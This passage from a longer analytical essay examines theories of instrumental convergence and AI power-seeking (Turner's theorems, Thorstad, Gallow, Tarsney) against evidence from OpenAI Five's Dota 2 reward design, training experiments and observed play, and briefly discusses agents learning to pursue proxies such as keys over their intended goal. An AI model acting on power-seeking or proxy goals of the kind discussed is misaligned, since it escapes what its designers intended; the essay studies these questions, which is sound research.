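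These theorems are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most rewards. Their proofs cover perfect play in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, though Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

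A more basic obstacle for Dota is that a theorem about most rewards does not establish what is best for one particular reward, such as a win-only reward. Destroying the enemy's ancient closes off everything else a team might have done in the game, but an agent with a win-only reward should still do it.

The philosopher David Thorstad turns this into a general objection. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't show how Thorstad will behave or how easily he could have turned out otherwise. Likewise, rearranging a win-only reward in Dota might attach the reward to an arbitrary position of heroes and creeps at minute 12, but nobody would train a team on that.

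Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how the model divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. If one answers that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of states no longer predicts what agents will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

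A second criticism, made by Gallow, is that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Gallow then assumes that an agent's desires are drawn at random. He finds that such desires tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and allow more choices later, but he finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

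Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closest to supporting Bostrom's view of resources. He compares two positions by the range of results, with their probabilities, that an agent could bring about from each. If one position offers everything the other does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Money, energy or computing power might widen the range in every direction, in which case practically any agent that cares how things turn out will choose the richer position. Gallow finds such results uninteresting when gaining the power requires no sacrifice, since birthday candles that required none would be useful in the same sense. Tarsney replies that his result also covers some choices that do require a sacrifice, because an agent that prefers the richer position will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

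He concedes that most real choices involve trade-offs, so neither position includes the other. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Different agents want different kinds of power. An agent that likes most outcomes will want protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that likes very few will want to make those few more likely.

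In Dota, gold in hand is close to Tarsney's ideal case, because a hero with 5,000 gold can buy whatever a hero with 2,000 can, and more. Earning the gold fits that case less well, because it takes time the hero could have spent attacking a tower. A win-only reward, however, removes the difficulty about unknown goals. Only a win or a loss counts, so a position is exactly as good as the highest chance of winning it offers. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. With a win-only reward, promoting the goal means raising the chance of a win.

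A perfect player with a win-only reward would farm only as long as another minute of farming added more to its chance of winning than anything else it could do, however much gold was left on the map. With OpenAI Five's shaped reward, the best policy might keep farming past that point, because the gold itself still earned reward.

### Does OpenAI Five show that such drives need no evolution?

Pinker, LeCun and Zador trace the human appetite for resources to natural selection. OpenAI Five looks like a counterexample, and the argument can be laid out in four lines:

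1. Natural selection gave OpenAI Five no drives.
2. OpenAI Five gathered resources.
3. If a system without evolved drives gathers resources, then a drive to gather resources does not need evolution.
4. So a drive to gather resources does not need evolution.

The first premise is true if it refers to biology. A sceptic who considered self-play close enough to natural selection would concede that ordinary training methods can do what natural selection did.

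The second premise is plainly true of gold, though less clearly of ground.

The third premise is the weak one, because gathering gold does not imply a drive to gather it. A script that attacks the weakest creep in reach also gathers gold, and nobody would say it has a drive. A drive in Omohundro's sense would have to appear without encouragement, but OpenAI rewarded gold during training.

The conclusion is true if "drive" only means reliably gathering gold, but the sceptics never denied that. They hold that a machine's goals come from somewhere other than its intelligence, and here engineers rewarded OpenAI Five for gaining gold. On this view, the designers supplied the drive, so OpenAI Five is an example of the sceptics' theory.

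A good reply is that the designers rewarded gold because it helps to win, so they themselves reasoned from a goal to a resource, as Bostrom says agents tend to do. They would probably also have rewarded gold if they had wanted a system that destroyed as many towers as possible, or one that kept its heroes alive as long as possible. On this account, the reward reflects instrumental convergence in the designers' reasoning.

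The reply shows that gold is useful for many goals in Dota. In Thorstad's terms, this is Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. He distinguishes it from Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. The designers made the step from usefulness to pursuit for the network by rewarding it for gold. They already knew the game well, so their reasoning is not evidence of what a system without that background would work out.

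The reply would be stronger if OpenAI had used potential-based shaping, which reflects gold's usefulness without adding to it. The best policy would then have been the same as with a win-only reward, and a near-perfect player that farmed would have done so because farming wins games. An imperfect network might still have kept farming habits it learned from the early rewards. The reward OpenAI did use gives a reason to farm apart from winning, through the standing reward for gold and the balance that is never taken back. Measuring how much of the farming comes from each reason requires changing the reward and training again.

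### What is rewarded and what is wanted

The argument so far has assumed that rewarding a network for gold makes it seek gold. Turner, who had proved the theorems about optimal policies, disputed that assumption in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that a reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and that a trained network does not necessarily seek the reward itself. What the network ends up pursuing, if anything, depends on which computations were strengthened.

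The point fits how PPO trained OpenAI Five. The network did not receive the reward as an input during play. One of its outputs predicted future reward and shared most of its parameters with the part that chose actions, but PPO used that prediction for training, not for choosing the heroes' moves.

The same farming could therefore have several causes. The network might have learned a habit of attacking low-health creeps, regardless of gold. It might pursue gold by any available means. Or it might pursue winning, and gold only as a means to that. These would look much alike in ordinary games, because killing low-health creeps earns gold and gold helps to win.

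In a simpler experiment, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, whose work Thorstad discusses, rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys. When they put it in places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It pursued the keys for their own sake, though they had only been a means of opening chests. This is another way an agent can come to gather resources without evolution and without any reward for the resource. The experiment also shows that a list of rewards is an unreliable guide to what an agent has learned to pursue.

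Thorstad doubts that such cases reveal much about advanced AI. He argues that the agents were very simple, and that systems trained on a wide range of situations have less opportunity to learn a means as if it were the end. OpenAI Five falls somewhere between the two, since it trained on only one game but on a great variety of situations within it.

The corresponding test in Dota would put the trained network into games where last hits bring no gold. If it kept striking creeps as before, last-hitting was a learned habit. If it switched to towers and enemy heroes, which still gave gold, it had been pursuing gold. Finding out whether it pursued gold for its own sake or as a means to winning would take a different test, with games where it still received gold but could not buy anything with it.

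## Training experiments that changed the reward

Finding out how much of OpenAI Five's farming helped it win requires training another agent with a changed reward and comparing the two. OpenAI made several such comparisons but did not have the resources to repeat the ten-month run for each. Most of the five-a-side comparisons covered only early training and used batches an eighth the size of Rerun's.

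The team usually compared agents by TrueSkill, a rating computed from game results. On the five-a-side scale, an agent that acts at random is rated 0, and the version that beat OG is rated 254. An agent rated 8.3 points above another wins about 80% of their games. Four small runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, so a gap of that size between two runs is little evidence that one run's settings are better.

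### Rewarding only the result

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI built a bot for one-against-one Dota, which is played in a single lane and is much shorter than a full game. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot was rewarded for winning and for basic measures such as health and last hits, and in August 2017 it beat several leading professionals. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that it had also trained a one-against-one bot with a win-only reward, using 4,500 processor cores and 16 GPUs, while OpenAI Five was using 128,000 cores and 256 GPUs. The bot learned about ten times more slowly than with the shaped reward, and its progress partly stalled midway. It reached a rating of 70, about the level of semi-professional players, while the best bot with a shaped reward had reached 90.

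This result started an argument on Reddit about whether OpenAI Five needed its shaped reward at all. gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thought that the shaping contributed fairly little, and that it made sense to put off removing it until the end because training was so expensive. Another commenter suspected that the shaped reward was the main reason the system worked, and that five-a-side Dota would be intractable without it.

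Shortly after the OG match, nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, said on Reddit that the team had used a win-only reward in games with one hero per side but not with five. The five-a-side run with that reward therefore came later and played no part in building the version that beat OG.

In that run, Berner and colleagues removed every reward except the one for winning. They also set the horizon to an hour, up from 180 seconds in the shaped run used for comparison. With a 180-second horizon, the network would have learned almost nothing about the first half of a game from a win-only reward. With a one-hour horizon, a win 20 minutes away keeps 72% of its value.

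The agent reached a rating of 155. It consistently beat a bot the team had scripted by hand, which surprised the researchers. But it needed many more games than the shaped run to reach a given level. After watching it play, they judged that it was less effective early in a game but had learned to coordinate fights toward the end.

| | One against one | Five against five |
|---|---|---|
| Rating with a win-only reward | 70 | 155 |
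| Rating with a shaped reward | 90 (best bot) | 254 (the version that beat OG, after far more training) |
| Scripted bot | No rating given | 100 to 105 |
| Learning speed | About ten times slower than with shaping | Much slower, no figure given |
| Horizon | Not given | 1 hour, against 180 seconds with shaping |

The two columns use different rating scales. A rating of 70 in the one-against-one game meant semi-professional play, whereas the scripted bot in the five-a-side game was rated about 105 and could beat beginners but not amateurs. So the win-only reward's ratings of 155 with five heroes and 70 with one do not mean that it worked better with five.

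The five-a-side run refutes the prediction that the game would be intractable without shaping. Gwern's view also looks too strong, at least for any practical amount of training. Shaped runs in the team's other small experiments passed 175, which on this scale would mean beating an agent rated 155 almost every time. But Berner and colleagues changed the reward and the horizon together, so their comparison cannot separate the two effects. A longer horizon can itself slow learning, because each decision is credited with much more of what happens later.

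### What the win-only agents collected

Neither account includes the gold, experience or last hits of an agent rewarded only for winning. Such an agent received no reward for gold, so any farming it learned would have been emergent acquisition. Those figures would therefore have answered the question about OpenAI Five more directly than anything else in the project.

An agent trained with a win-only reward can learn to farm through its own predictions of future reward. In OpenAI's version of PPO, how strongly an action was reinforced depended on the rewards that followed and on changes in these predictions. The weight on later rewards and changes fell by about 5% at each step, so those ten seconds after an action had only about 2% of the weight of immediate ones. A last hit normally earned a reward immediately. With a win-only reward it earned none, and the network became more likely to repeat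 it only if its predicted chance of winning rose. The network therefore had to learn that gold is associated with winning before it could learn to collect gold.

Two features of the training probably made that easier. Heroes started each training game with random variations in level, experience and gold, so the network saw richer and poorer teams from the first minute and could learn which ones tended to win. Scripts also spent the gold on sensible items, so the network did not have to learn what to buy.

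In the one-against-one game, the win-only bot probably farmed fairly well, since a duel in one lane offers little to do besides killing creeps and fighting the opponent, and semi-professionals are good at last hits. But a bot can farm respectably and still lose. OpenAI reported in 2017 that its scripted one-against-one bot got 70 of a possible 101 last hits in ten minutes on an empty lane, yet lost to reasonable human players. The best trained bot would have got about 97. A bot might also win by killing its opponent while farming only moderately.

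The five-a-side result is weaker evidence that an agent rewarded only for winning learns to seek gold and experience. The win-only agent won fights late in the game, when heroes without levels or items are nearly useless, so its heroes must have acquired both. But they could have done so without trying to, because every hero in Dota receives a small steady income of gold, and heroes that fight in the lanes gain experience and more gold without farming. The agent's weak start is another reason for doubt, since human teams farm most carefully in the opening minutes. The agent may have learned to fight for the win and gained most of its gold without seeking it.

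### A habit that nobody paid for

OpenAI had better evidence of unrewarded behaviour from a training run meant, as usual, to improve play. The behaviour was creep blocking, in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps at the start of a game to slow them down. The two sides' creeps then meet closer to that hero's tower, where farming is safer for the hero and more dangerous for its opponent.

In 2017 OpenAI trained creep blocking separately, with its own reward, because it happens before the opponent appears. An improved version of this behavior raised the one-against-one bot's rating by one point. The following year, a team member left a two-against-two model training while he was on holiday, to see how much more it would improve. When he returned, the model had learned to creep block without any reward for it. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018)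 reported the same of the new bots in general, though OpenAI's account mentions only the two-against-two model.

Creep blocking is a small case of taking control of ground, and it is a good candidate for emergent acquisition. It is less certain why the network learned to do it. OpenAI doesn't describe the rewards in that run, but the usual ones rewarded last hits and penalized deaths. If the run used them, a better position in the lane led to more last hits and fewer deaths within a minute or two. Creep blocking would then have been a means to rewarded gold, and the network need not have connected it with winning. It is also a single observation, and OpenAI gives neither the length of the run nor how often the model blocked.

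### Five heroes in one lane

A reward for gold did not guarantee that OpenAI Five collected the gold available. For example, its heroes habitually grouped in one lane. Berner and colleagues call this habit a local minimum, meaning that small changes to it make things worse even though a very different way of playing would be better. A hero that leaves the group immediately gives up its share of the fights, and it gains little from farming alone until it has learned to do that well. A network that learns by small corrections can therefore stay in a local minimum for a long time.

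The researchers added the lane penalty to break the habit. When they later compared a run with random lane assignments to one without them, they found little difference in rating and concluded that the measure may not have been necessary.

That finding has two possible explanations. The team without lane assignments may have learned on its own to spread out and collect gold from the other lanes. Or it may have kept grouping and lost little, because at the modest skill level of a small run, strong fighting can make up for uncollected gold. The comparison used ratings and did not record where the heroes stood, so it cannot show which explanation is right. It does suggest that the lane penalty contributed little to the system's skill.

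### Looking further ahead

A short horizon would be expected to produce the preference for quick fights over distant gold, and Berner and colleagues tested the horizon separately. They took a skilled agent that had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with different horizons, keeping one copy at 180 seconds. They started from a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. Copies with longer horizons won more often against the original agent, up to the longest horizons tested, which were 6 to 12 minutes, but each further increase brought a smaller gain.

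Time weighting also reduces later rewards, so the horizon makes a large difference to the value of farming for the future. The table shows how much gold a hero must gain ten minutes later to make up for 100 gold given up now.

| Horizon | Value a reward keeps over ten minutes, before time weighting | Gold needed in ten minutes to justify giving up 100 now |
|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 3.6% | about 4,700 |
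| 6 minutes | 19% | about 880 |
| 12 minutes | 43% | about 380 |

With the shortest horizon, almost no investment could bring enough later reward to be worthwhile. Longer horizons made patience more worthwhile and gave much more weight to winning, so the improvement may have come from better farming, a closer connection between reward and winning, or both. Berner and colleagues conclude that their method could credit actions for results 6 to 12 minutes later. They do not say what the improved agents did differently.

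In the same Reddit session, a colleague of nadipity made a comment that fits their conclusion. He or she said that moving heroes between lanes early in the game had been easier to learn than expected, even though it immediately reduced the reward. A hero stops farming while it walks across the map, so the network had learned to give up gold for a later gain.

OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, Dota's biggest annual tournament, in August 2018. Jonathan Raiman of the OpenAI team told Synced (2018) that he was concerned that putting long-term goals ahead of short-term reward might have left the heroes with less gold in the early game. The Register (2018) reported that after the first defeat the engineers changed the reward in the hope of winning the second game. Two games against different opponents cannot confirm Raiman's suspicion or show whether the new reward was better.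 Berner and colleagues later wrote that human intuition, especially under time pressure, is a poor way to choose a training run's settings.

### Sharing the reward among heroes

To test team spirit, Berner and colleagues did small training runs, each with a different fixed setting, and measured how soon each reached a given rating. Heroes with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125. Settings of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and 0.5 was best at ratings of 150 and 175. The researchers expected a team spirit of 1 to be best later, since it rewards the team's actual goal, but these runs stopped too early to show it.

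The quick start at low settings supports the researchers' reason for beginning the main run at 0.3. It does not show that gold was the reward responsible, since the setting changes the value of deaths, kills and health in the same way. Brooke Chan, an OpenAI engineer quoted in downes.ca's *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, said that as the researchers raised the setting, the heroes fought together more and did more to save one another.

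Reward sharing may also have determined whether the network could learn to handle Divine Rapier, an expensive and powerful weapon that drops when its holder dies and can be picked up by either team. Team spirit never exceeded 0.8 during the training of Rerun, and both the reward and the rating began to fall as heroes started to use Rapiers. When the researchers repeated the run without the item, the rating kept rising. OpenAI Five did not have this problem, and the researchers suspect this is because it first encountered the Rapier after its team spirit had reached 1. An item that can change hands in a moment may make rewards too variable for the network to learn to predict. The researchers did not test this explanation.

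### More wins for the same reward

The 128 parameters that a team member set to zero were left over from another experiment with team spirit. Early on, the researchers chose one of four team spirit values at random for each game. Each value had its own row of 128 numbers, which the network received as input to indicate which value applied. The researchers soon gave up the idea, but removing an input from a partly trained network was difficult, so they left one row permanently in place. That row then had the same effect in every game, and training could adjust it like any other part of the network.

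The altered model won 55% of games against the original, a gain of slightly more than one TrueSkill point. This is small compared with the gain from months of training, but it took no extra resources. The shaped reward did not increase, even though it included a bonus for winning.

The altered model could have won more often without a visible rise in its total reward. At 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, a team that won 55% of its games gained an average of 0.5 per hero from results alone. A gold lead of about 800, built up steadily over a 30-minute game, was worth as much. If the altered model won more often but collected slightly less gold, its total would have stayed the same. Even without that loss of gold, a difference of 0.5 would be hard to see among all the other rewards in a game. For a decision 20 minutes before the end, discounting reduced the 0.5 to about 0.12.

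Here a player improved but its shaped reward did not increase, so that reward did not measure the chance of winning. If the extra rewards had been potential-based, any difference in total reward would have come from the results of the games.

This explanation doesn't cover one odd result. The researchers also moved the 128 numbers in other, random directions, and the model got worse each time. They do not know why zero should be special. They also give no breakdown of the rewards before and after the change, so the mismatch could have come from the rewards for towers, health or kills as easily as from the reward for gold.

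## Observed play: farming, map control and resource trades

The training experiments compared ratings and recorded little about what the heroes did. Players and commentators described the matches against people in detail, but nobody replayed the same match with a different reward. It is therefore only possible to compare each habit in OpenAI Five's play with the list of rewards and judge how much of it the rewards explain.

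### The games

Berner and colleagues list 24 games against human teams, from OpenAI's own staff to the world champions.

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Length in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | Staff and audience teams | 4–0 | 15 to 32 |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Wins 22 and 25, loss 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Win 17, losses 39 and 49 |
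| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese veterans | 0–2 | 52 and 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 32 to 49 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24 to 28 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17 to 32 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38 and 21 |

OpenAI Five won all 16 games that ended within 35 minutes. It won only three of the eight that lasted longer, and those three came after August 2018. A game can run long simply because the opponent is good, so the lengths alone do not show that the system was weak late in a game. Still, no team on the list ever beat it quickly. (The same length, 31:33, appears for three different games and 20:51 for two, so one or two may be copying errors.)

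The last and largest set of games was the Arena, an online event from 18 to 21 April 2019 in which the public could play against OpenAI Five. The event drew 3,193 teams, who played 7,257 games, and 29 of those teams won a total of 42 games. The published win rate of 99.4% includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some right after choosing heroes. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. OpenAI had fixed the network's parameters beforehand, so the system did not learn during the event.

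The Arena results show a lot about OpenAI Five's strength but little about how it played. Berner and colleagues do not explain how the 29 teams that beat it won. When a Reddit user asked the developers for statistics, including gold per minute, Jonathan Raiman replied that OpenAI planned to publish an analysis and the replay files. Berner and colleagues later reported total wins and losses, but not gold per minute or net worth. The published descriptions of the farming are all in words, though anyone could extract each hero's gold throughout the game from the full replays OpenAI released of the matches against OG.

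### Farming and the division of gold

Early versions of OpenAI Five were not especially good at collecting gold, even though every unit of it earned reward. William Lee, a professional commentator known as Blitz, watched the June 2018 test matches and, according to OpenAI, rated the system's last-hitting at about the level of the median Dota player. Berner and colleagues write that the heroes at that stage went for large group fights instead of building up resources. They could win in under 20 minutes if the fights went well, but fell far behind and could not recover if the other team declined to fight.

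OpenAI Five's apparent preference for fighting over farming was probably due in part to poor skill, since a hero that misses many last hits earns less from a lane than a good player would. It was also partly due to the match rules, which until August 2018 gave every hero its own courier that opponents could not kill. In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI traced the system's high-pressure style to these couriers, which kept bringing healing items so that heroes with low health could go on attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. A short horizon does not explain the preference, because a last hit gives its reward immediately.

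In June 2018 OpenAI interpreted the neglected farming more favourably. Because grouping up to attack towers takes time, it concluded that the system was giving up short-term gold for long-term rewards such as map control. It took this as support for its belief that the system optimized over a long horizon. The inference is weak, because a group that left the creeps for a tower was pursuing a larger reward only a minute or two away. With full sharing, an outer tower was worth the gold of more than fifty melee creeps.

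The June 2018 version of OpenAI Five gave its supports a lot of early gold and experience, which supports in human teams usually go without. OpenAI thought this let the team's damage peak sooner, so that it could press an early advantage. A simpler explanation is the reward itself. At a team spirit of 0.3, a hero's reward for collecting gold was more than ten times its reward when a teammate collected the same amount, so a support had little reason to leave creeps for a core. OpenAI raised team spirit during training, so the habit may have formed while the heroes were effectively competing with each other and then lasted.

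Berner and colleagues report that later versions of OpenAI Five moved towards human practice and began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes. A writer for the Dota statistics site Dotabuff, who rewatched both games against OG, found that the system still spread resources more evenly than people do. Human teams often have a support at about level three after ten minutes. OpenAI Five had none, and its total gold and levels were generally higher than OG's. For the first 15 to 20 minutes, any of its heroes could lead an attack. After that, the better farmers pulled ahead, though by less than in a human team.

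Jesse Vainikka, who played for OG as JerAx, described the same thing in LiquidDota's interview *Jerax*. He said that having cores farm while supports do not is a strong habit, but not right in every game. When a team splits the farm and everyone has items before a fight, he said, "You can't just nullify one guy". He added that he had long doubted the way human teams distribute gold, so he was already sympathetic to this approach.

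By then team spirit had been 1 for months, so the direct reward for gold no longer favoured any hero over another. The division of gold among heroes is therefore the best candidate in OpenAI Five's farming for a strategy that was not directly rewarded. The network may have learned which heroes use gold best.

Two simpler explanations would produce a similar pattern. Strong heroes kill creeps faster and can farm in more dangerous places, so most of the gold will go to them even if the team only tries to collect as much as possible. The even division early in the game may be a by-product of constant movement between lanes, because whichever hero happens to be in a lane takes its creeps. Neither explanation requires any connection between who holds the gold and who wins. The replays could help to separate them by showing whether, when two heroes could have taken the same creep equally easily,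 it went to the hero that gains more from items. A reader of the Dotabuff article asked whether cores or supports took the last hits in the lanes, which the article does not say.

The small pool of heroes also limits what can be concluded from how OpenAI Five divided its gold. Other readers objected that few of the 17 heroes can hold a tower alone against a group, and few become overwhelming with enough items. An even division of gold might lose against such heroes. If so, the network found a good division for the reduced game it played, but human teams may still be right to divide gold unevenly in the full game.

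The system also left gold uncollected. A forest camp receives new creeps at fixed times, but only if it is empty, so a team that leaves one creep alive loses the next group. During the Arena, a player asked why the heroes did this in their own forest. nadipity replied that it was unclear whether they understood the rule, and even less clear whether they understood the timing. The system had not fully learned to farm, even though it was rewarded directly for gold and, since October 2018, had received a countdown to the next group as an input.

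### Lanes, towers and vision

In 2018, OpenAI described a lane trade in which the heroes gave up their own safe lane to hold the enemy's. The strategy impressed people who knew the game. Professional teams had adopted it only in the previous few years, and Lee said he learned it after eight years of play, when the professional team Team Liquid told him about it. Brooke Chan of OpenAI told The Register that the system developed the strategy through self-play.

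Under the published weights, swapping one outer tower for another gives no net reward if both fall at once, since each hero gains 2.25 for the enemy's tower and loses 2.25 for its own. Later rewards count for less, so the team that takes its tower first benefits. With full reward sharing and the longest horizon, a team that takes a tower at minute 8 and loses one at minute 10 comes out ahead by the equivalent of about 400 gold. The trade also denies gold to the enemy's main farmer, which was rewarded as much as earning it, and moves the fight to towers that the enemy finds harder to defend. Nearly all of the trade's value could therefore reach the network as reward within a few minutes, so little of it would require an understanding of territory.

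OpenAI Five also emphasized towers against OG. Vainikka said that it was at its best between minutes 5 and 15, when it blocked whatever OG tried to do while taking towers. He said that human players do not care much about towers and naturally respond to a stronger group by spreading out and attacking elsewhere. He thought that OG had been too confident in accepting fights. Win.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that in the second game the system was taking barracks by minute 17, and OG conceded soon afterwards.

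Winning in this way does not show whether the network valued towers for their reward or because destroying them helps win games. Two small errors are more informative because they involve buildings whose reward did not match their usefulness. One involves the barracks. Each lane has one for melee creeps and one for the ranged creep, and players usually destroy the melee barracks first because stronger melee creeps do more for an attack. The reward was 6 for either. Przemysław Dębiak, a developer who took part in the Reddit session as FakePsyho, said that choosing the melee barracks was one of the things the system had found unexpectedly hard to learn. He allowed a small chance that the humans were wrong. If they were right, the network followed a reward that ignored a difference that matters for winning.

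The other error was noticed by test teams. nadipity said they had seen the system place too much importance on the Radiant's outer safe-lane tower when it played as the Dire. The reward gave all outer towers the same weight, so it cannot account for a fixation on one of them. Behaviour that the reward does not explain can therefore be a bad habit as well as a strategy.

Most observers mentioned OpenAI Five's constant movement between lanes, which players call rotation. Human players mostly stay in one lane early in the game and change once or twice. According to Dotabuff, OpenAI Five looked for a chance to attack elsewhere as soon as a hero reached level three, whether the hero was a core or a support. Two or three heroes would converge on a lane, kill an opponent and move on, while a teammate who stayed behind collected the experience. The Dotabuff writer recalled that the star player of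 CDEC, a Chinese team, had farmed in a similar roaming way on the team's run to second place at The International in 2015.

Most of this follows easily from the rewards. A successful ambush brings gold and experience for the kill, lowers the reward of the victim's team and often leaves a tower undefended. The scroll that teleports the attacker costs gold, but spending gold did not reduce the reward, so the hero gave up only the farming it missed on the way. The rest is judging when an ambush will work, which is more a matter of skill than of motive.

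Vision is a counter-example, because it matters a great deal in Dota but the reward had no entry for it. OpenAI added wards to the training only between June and August 2018, as it announced before its August benchmark match. After that match, OpenAI (2018) explained that one network output had at first controlled both moving and placing wards, so heroes often dropped wards in the direction they were walking. The developers split the output in two. Later that month, Synced's *Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International* (2018) still listed wards in the wrong positions among the system's mistakes against paiN Gaming.

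OpenAI Five's warding was still not good in April 2019. One Arena player had seen four wards on the same spot. Susan Zhang, another developer, suggested that heroes dropped wards to make room for more valuable items. nadipity pointed out that a script bought the wards and that heroes often used up unwanted deliveries immediately. Dębiak called the warding "way worse than expected" and thought it had been better in the benchmark match eight months earlier. According to machine learning blogger Alex Irpan, Johan Sundstein, who played for OG as N0tail, also saw exploitable weaknesses in how the system played around vision.

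The network received plentiful reward for gold and towers and became excellent at taking towers, but it received none for information and stayed poor at gathering it. That is what one would expect if direct reward mainly determined what the network learned, though other factors could also have contributed. Placing a ward is a rare action whose benefit comes minutes later and depends on several heroes, so it would be hard to learn under any reward that did not include it. The network also trained against copies of itself, which may seldom have punished a lack of vision. Dębiak suspected that some of the weak points came from the developers' mistakes. The warding does show that a learning system can remain poor at seeking a resource that helps it win, even when that resource is available throughout 45,000 years of play.

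### Buybacks, spells and risk

Buybacks surprised human viewers most in the OG match. Dotabuff reports that from about level nine, OpenAI Five bought most of its dead heroes back immediately. Often there was no fight to return to, and the hero teleported to a shrine and started farming in the forest. In a human player this is usually a sign of frustration. The Dotabuff writer thought it worked for OpenAI Five because the team kept its lead in experience, kept its creeps advancing in the lanes and always had five heroes for a fight. The even division of gold kept each buyback affordable. Irpan was less sure, and thought that early buybacks might have some value or that the system might just play strangely and win anyway.

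The reward does not subtract the gold spent on a buyback. Suppose a revived hero collects 200 gold and 300 experience that it would have missed while dead. With full sharing, this adds 0.36 to each hero's reward before time weighting. The drawback comes later, when the hero has to wait longer for its next item. A network that looks some minutes ahead can learn to account for this delay, but the immediate reward always favours returning. Such a reward should therefore encourage frequent buybacks that seem unnecessary.

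A script decided when to buy back until 14 December 2018. When the developers first tried to hand the decision to the network all at once, it used buybacks worse than the script had, and its wider strategy began to adapt to games in which both sides misused them. They then gave the network control in a growing share of the training games. The system's rating rose faster at around this time, but a major update to Dota arrived within a week of the change. Berner and colleagues suspect that the rise is partly due to older versions being rated on the updated game, which they had never trained on. So the ratings do not show whether the network's buybacks were better than the script's.

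Saving gold for a buyback would be stronger evidence of planning than spending it, because the reward gave no credit for holding gold in reserve. But Berner and colleagues thank Adam Michalik in their acknowledgements for a "buyback saving strategy", which suggests that here too a rule written by people decided, at least in part, when to save gold.

Berner and colleagues found that the final system also used up items and powerful abilities more readily than human players, who tend to keep them for a better opportunity. These abilities have long cooldowns, during which the hero cannot use them again. The reward did not penalize putting an ability on cooldown and penalized spending mana only temporarily, and a script restocked most consumable items without reducing the reward. But time weighting and discounting favored using abilities early. Even with the longest horizon, a spell saved for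 two minutes had to earn about 28% more reward to be worth the wait.

In 2018 the same tendency had looked like a fault. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) described heroes casting powerful spells with few or no enemies nearby. In live comments collected by gwern, Mike Cook, a games and AI researcher at the University of Falmouth, noted one hero using a disabling spell on a single small creep and another casting its most important spell with no enemies near it. By 2019 observers described the tendency as a difference in style rather than a series of errors. The relevant rewards had not obviously changed, so the better timing probably came from more training.

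The reward gave health more weight as it ran low. At a fifth of its health, a hero lost about three times as much reward for each further point as it did near full health, and dying brought an additional penalty. This should have made weak heroes cautious, but Berner and colleagues observed that OpenAI Five seemed to know precisely when an attack at low health was worth the risk, while human players often hold back. Such attacks show good judgment in trading health for other things, such as the gold from a kill, but the reward covered both sides of the trade. The Verge's *Humans grab victory in first of three Dota 2 matches against OpenAI* (2018) praised another habit that fits the reward. The system gave up isolated heroes whom a human team might have tried, and failed, to save, and each hero that dies in a failed rescue adds another penalty.

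Risk-taking could reveal more, because the rewards for gold and for winning can favor different choices. The gold reward is the same per unit whether a team is ahead or behind, so a gamble that gains or loses 1,000 gold with equal chances has an expected gold reward of zero for either team. To maximize its chance of winning, however, a team that is far behind should accept the gamble, because it is likely to lose anyway, and a team that is far ahead should refuse it.

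Vainikka described play that fits the second pattern, saying that OpenAI Five was willing to do more when it was behind and very conservative when it was winning. Berner and colleagues report nearly the opposite from human players, who commented that the system applied pressure when it had a significant advantage, and avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. The behavior they describe does not require the system to consider winning, because a weaker team can expect to lose fights, and losing fights reduces its reward. *The Verge* reported in *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* (2018) that in August 2018 the system found it hard to recover once it was well behind, and that commentators guessed it was used to steady, predictable victories.

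Each description may be true of a different version or moment. OpenAI Five could press for towers and still refuse risky fights. But OG was ahead only briefly in two games, so Vainikka's remark about how OpenAI Five played when losing rests on little evidence. If the replays confirmed it, his observation would be among the better evidence that the reward for winning shaped decisions that the reward for gold could not explain.

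### Roshan and the August 2018 defeats

If a reward is too large, a team should sometimes give up something more useful to collect it. The Aegis is a natural case to check because gaining it earned as much reward in the final list as winning the game. Both defeats at The International in August 2018 involved Roshan, who drops the Aegis.

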